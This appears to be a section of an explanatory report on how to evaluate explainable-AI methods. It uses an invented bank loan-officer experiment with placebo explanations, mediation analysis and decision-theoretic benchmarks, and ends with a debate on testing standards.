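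Satisfaction ratings are a reasonable measure when the goal is for staff to accept a system, but a poor measure of whether the system deserves acceptance, as the experiments with placebo explanations also showed. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

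### Whether people can act on an explanation

A test of an explanation for a refused applicant should measure whether she does something useful with it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) provides a catalogue for planning such a test, which lists 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with that information. The catalogue is based on interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers, who imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose or to place students in courses.

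Developers can use the catalogue to state in advance which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk. Its developers might expect a risk score to change which cases the workers investigate. If the workers mostly respond to the score by consulting a colleague, the developers could add information that helps them discuss the case.

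The catalogue covers actions within the system, such as requesting more information (200 instances), actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist (270), and "mental state actions", such as comparing the output with one's own knowledge (2,190). Mansi and colleagues include mental state actions because people have to recognise their options before they can act on them.

But this makes the test easier to pass. One doctor responded to information about the model by trusting the application more, and a placebo explanation could also have that effect. Unless the goal is a change of mind, it seems safer to count only actions that someone else can observe. The catalogue also records what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation, so it is a source of hypotheses. Nobody has yet shown that explanations designed with it work better.

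A test with both wrong and correct decisions, like the one needed for the delivery riders' fines, would also suit loan applicants. Researchers could give people invented bank files and refusal letters, with an error in half of the files. They would also have to provide a form for reporting mistakes, because without one they could not tell who had noticed an error and who had not.

The interviews also suggest that explanations of the model may omit what people want most. Participants mentioned references to sources they trusted, such as research papers, medical guidelines or teaching standards, more often than any other kind of information.

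### A study for one goal

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to catch recommendations that the model bases on a wrong figure, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one. The bank should first ask whether it needs explanations for this. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. If a program could compare every figure with the applicant's documents, the bank could run that program instead. Suppose the documents vary too much for such a program to work.

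The bank then has to decide what counts as a correct decision. It has senior staff review 100 past applications thoroughly and takes their decisions as correct. Waiting to see which loans customers repay would take years, and the bank would never find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Judged against the staff's decisions, the model's recommendation is right for 80 applications and wrong for 20.

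The bank randomly assigns officers to four groups, which all judge the same 100 applications. The first group works without AI. The second sees only the model's recommendations. The third sees the recommendations and a placebo explanation, such as "The model considered this applicant's financial details", with the same layout and about the same length as the real one. The fourth sees the recommendations and the real explanation, which shows the income figure the model used next to the figure on the payslip. The results below are invented.

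| Average per officer | No AI | AI alone | AI with placebo | AI with real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | – | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The last group makes 12 more correct decisions than the first. Six of them come from the recommendations alone. The placebo adds two more by making officers more compliant, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Only the remaining four come from the content of the real explanation, and all four are mistakes that officers caught. If the bank had tested only the first and last groups, it might have credited the explanation with all 12. The officers with the real explanation also do better than the model's 80, so they achieve complementary performance.

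The number of officers matters as much as the design. If officers' scores within a group have a standard deviation of 10, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 4² ≈ 98

officers. Detecting the placebo's effect of 2 would take four times as many. With 20 officers in each group, the bank would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the explanation was useless. It should therefore decide beforehand what size of improvement would justify the cost, and check afterwards whether the data rule out an improvement of that size.

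### How much of the effect comes from understanding

The table shows that the explanation worked but not how. In the model by Langer and colleagues, understanding is the mediator between the explanation and the goal. To examine this, the bank also gives officers a ten-question test on how the model uses the figures in an application. Let X be 1 for officers with the real explanation and 0 for those with the placebo, M the test score, and Y the number of correct decisions. Leaving out random variation,

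M = m₀ + a × X

Y = y₀ + d × X + b × M

Here a is the explanation's effect on understanding, b is the effect of one more point of understanding on decisions, and d is the direct effect, which covers every route that bypasses understanding as the test measures it. Putting the expression for M into the equation for Y gives

total effect = d + a × b

Suppose the real explanation raises the average test score by 2 points, and officers within the same group make 1.5 more correct decisions for each additional point they score. The indirect effect through understanding is then 2 × 1.5 = 3 more correct decisions. Since the total effect is 4, the direct effect is 1. It might come from officers who noticed that two numbers differed without learning anything about the model.

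The two effects can also cancel out. If the explanation were so persuasive that its direct effect was −3, the total effect would be zero, even though officers understood the model better and used that understanding well. The bank could then keep the information and make the wording less persuasive.

The weakest estimate is b, because the bank did not assign understanding at random. Officers who understood the explanation may differ from those who didn't in other ways that affect their decisions. The bank did assign the explanation at random, which made the groups alike on average beforehand, so it can trust the total effect of 4 and the gain of 2 points in understanding.

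For example, suppose half of the officers in each group are experienced. They score 2 points higher on the test than their colleagues and make 3 more correct decisions, entirely because they know more about lending. The test score has no effect on anyone's decisions. Within each group, officers with 2 more points still make 3 more correct decisions, so the analysis again finds b = 3/2 = 1.5, an indirect effect of 3 and a direct effect of 1. The true indirect effect is 0 and the true direct effect is 4.

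The bank could compare only officers with similar experience, but they might still differ in care or motivation, which are harder to measure. A better approach is a second experiment that changes understanding directly. The bank could teach a random half of its officers how the model uses income, without giving any officer explanations. If the trained officers catch more mistakes than the others, understanding probably helps, although training may also make people more attentive.

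The timing of the test can also affect the results. If officers take it before they decide, the questions may draw their attention to things they would normally overlook, and if they take it afterwards, they may have learned from making the decisions. The bank can avoid both problems by testing a separate group of officers who see the explanations but make no decisions, though it then can't link each officer's understanding to that officer's decisions.

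### Finding the step that failed

If the real explanation did no better than the placebo, researchers can use five questions from Langer and colleagues to find out why. The questions start with the goal, work back to the method, and then cover the circumstances.

| Question from Langer and colleagues, simplified | What the bank could check |
|---|---|
| Who are the stakeholders, what do they want, and do they have it? | Whether officers reject more of the wrong recommendations |
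| Do they understand enough, and the right things? | Whether officers can tell which figures a recommendation depends on |
| Does the information, in this form, help them understand? | Whether officers can correctly restate the explanation in their own words |
| Can the method provide the right information at all? | Whether the explanation accurately shows the figures the model used |
| Do the circumstances help or get in the way? | Whether officers have time to look at the payslip |

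If officers given the real explanation scored no higher on the test than those given the placebo, the explanation failed before it could improve their understanding. The bank could then ask some of the officers who saw real explanations to restate one. If they confuse the model's income figure with the one on the payslip, the bank should change the layout. If they read everything correctly but the wrong figure was an old debt that the explanation doesn't show, the bank has to add that information, or choose another method if the current one cannot supply it.

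If the officers did understand but made no better decisions, they may have known exactly which figure to check but had only three minutes for each application. Langer and colleagues conclude in such cases that the explanation method has done what it can, since explanations can only increase understanding, but that conclusion would be premature here.

This is why the question about circumstances matters, and the bank can test it by giving a random half of the officers more time. The explanation may also be at fault if it is so persuasive that officers follow the model despite what they know.

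The same questions can help someone choose a method. If users want a fair system, Langer and colleagues first ask what kind of fairness the users mean, then what they would have to understand to judge it, and only then which method could give them that understanding. They suggest either scores for features such as race or comparisons between groups. The bank that used postcodes would have missed the gap in approval rates if it had relied on scores, because ethnicity scored zero, but would have found it by comparing groups.

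### How much an ideal user could gain

Before recruiting any officers, the bank could calculate whether the explanation contains enough information to be worth testing. Hullman, Guo and colleagues have proposed doing this with benchmarks from decision theory, which compare how well an ideal user would do with and without the explanation. An ideal user knows how often each recommendation is right when it comes with a given explanation, and always chooses the decision with the best expected result.

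Let r be the recommendation, e the explanation, and u(k) the payoff of decision k. The value of the explanation to this user is

V = E[ maxₖ E(u(k) | r, e) ] − E[ maxₖ E(u(k) | r) ]

where the first term is the expected payoff of the best decisions with the explanation and the second is the same without it.

In the bank's study, an ideal user who sees only the recommendations should follow them all, which gives 80 correct decisions. Suppose the explanation reveals that the two income figures differ for 25 applications. The recommendation is wrong for 15 of these and right for the other 10, where the error was too small to matter. Of the 75 applications with matching figures, the recommendation is right for 70. The ideal user rejects the recommendation when the figures differ and follows it otherwise, which gives 15 + 70 = 85 correct decisions. The explanation therefore gives the ideal user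 5 more correct decisions per 100 applications.

The benchmark depends on how serious each error is. If all errors count equally, the 82 correct decisions that the officers made with the real explanation seem close to the ideal. Suppose instead that following a wrong recommendation costs the bank 3 and rejecting a right one costs 1. The ideal user's decisions then cost the bank 60 without the explanation and 5 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 25 with it. The officers followed 14 wrong recommendations and rejected 4 right ones, so their decisions cost 14 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 46. By this measure, they are far from making full use of the explanation, and better training or a clearer warning might help a lot.

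If V is close to zero, people who rely on the recommendation and the explanation can't gain much from what the explanation contains, however well the bank presents it. They may still behave differently, as officers did with the placebo. If V is large but people don't improve, the explanation contains useful information that they aren't using.

The result also depends on what else the user is assumed to know. A SHAP score is calculated from the model and the application, so an ideal user with both, and unlimited time, could calculate it herself and would gain nothing from seeing it. Real officers gain from explanations partly because they lack that time. Their gain can also exceed V. In the example, they improved by 6 over AI alone because the explanation also led them to follow more of the correct recommendations, which the ideal user was already doing.

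A benchmark of this kind needs a specific decision and reliable data on which decisions were right. It suits loan officers better than refused applicants, because the bank mostly doesn't know what options an applicant has. The bank should also work out the ideal strategy on one set of applications and score it on another, or the score will partly reflect chance patterns in the first set.

Another way to save on experiments is to simulate the user with a program or language model that receives the explanation and does the task in a person's place. About 4% of the papers in the survey of 617 claimed to have simulated a user study. If the simulated user can't find the wrong figure with the explanation, the developers may have left something out, and they can correct that before paying any participants. The experiments in which language models tried to work out another model's secret rule or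 predict its behaviour also used this method, since they tested whether a tool's output was useful to a capable reader.

But a language model simulating a user never gets tired and may already be able to interpret SHAP scores, so testing with it might not reveal the misreadings that Xuan and colleagues found in people. Developers could instruct the model to imitate people's mistakes, but they would first have to compare it with real people on the same task. Until they do, simulated users can help them reject poor explanations early, but cannot establish that the remaining ones help people.

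### Whether to settle the tests before building more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building explanation methods before deciding what those methods should achieve and how to measure it. As a result, new methods accumulate without anyone knowing whether they are improvements. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to prioritize definitions, goals and tests, but do not call for a pause in building methods.

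Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that many existing methods may be so flawed that it would be better to abandon them and try something new than to develop a theory of them. They answer that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quickly built methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. The researchers accept that this speed has value, but expect clear principles to achieve more in the long run. They offer little evidence for this prediction.

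The objection that most deserves attention is that explanation methods might improve the way deep learning did, with engineers building systems that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, whereas research on explanations has no such measure.

This is a good argument for better tests, but a weaker one for settling definitions first. Deep learning researchers didn't have to agree on what intelligence is to count how many images a program labelled correctly. Similarly, researchers have compared explanations by whether people using them spot a wrong path through a maze or identify a planted trojan, without a general definition of "explanation". Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves call that definition the "holy grail" and accept that a method's goal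 doesn't need to be stated mathematically, as long as it is clear what the method explains and to whom.

Researchers also disagree about how much testing a new method needs. Suh and colleagues compare explanation methods to drugs, which no company would sell without clinical trials, however convincing the biology. But drug companies first test compounds in the laboratory and give people only the promising ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly accept tests without people for immature methods. They also hold that an evaluation should match the claim. By that rule, a paper introducing a method would need a human study if it claimed that the scores helped loan officers, but not if it claimed only that they were faithful.

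Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five criteria for papers: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They acknowledge that perhaps no paper meets all five, although papers have met each one separately. They also want reviewers to treat a well-designed test as a contribution in its own right. Otherwise, a researcher who spends a year testing an existing method with loan officers may find it harder to publish than one who invents another method.
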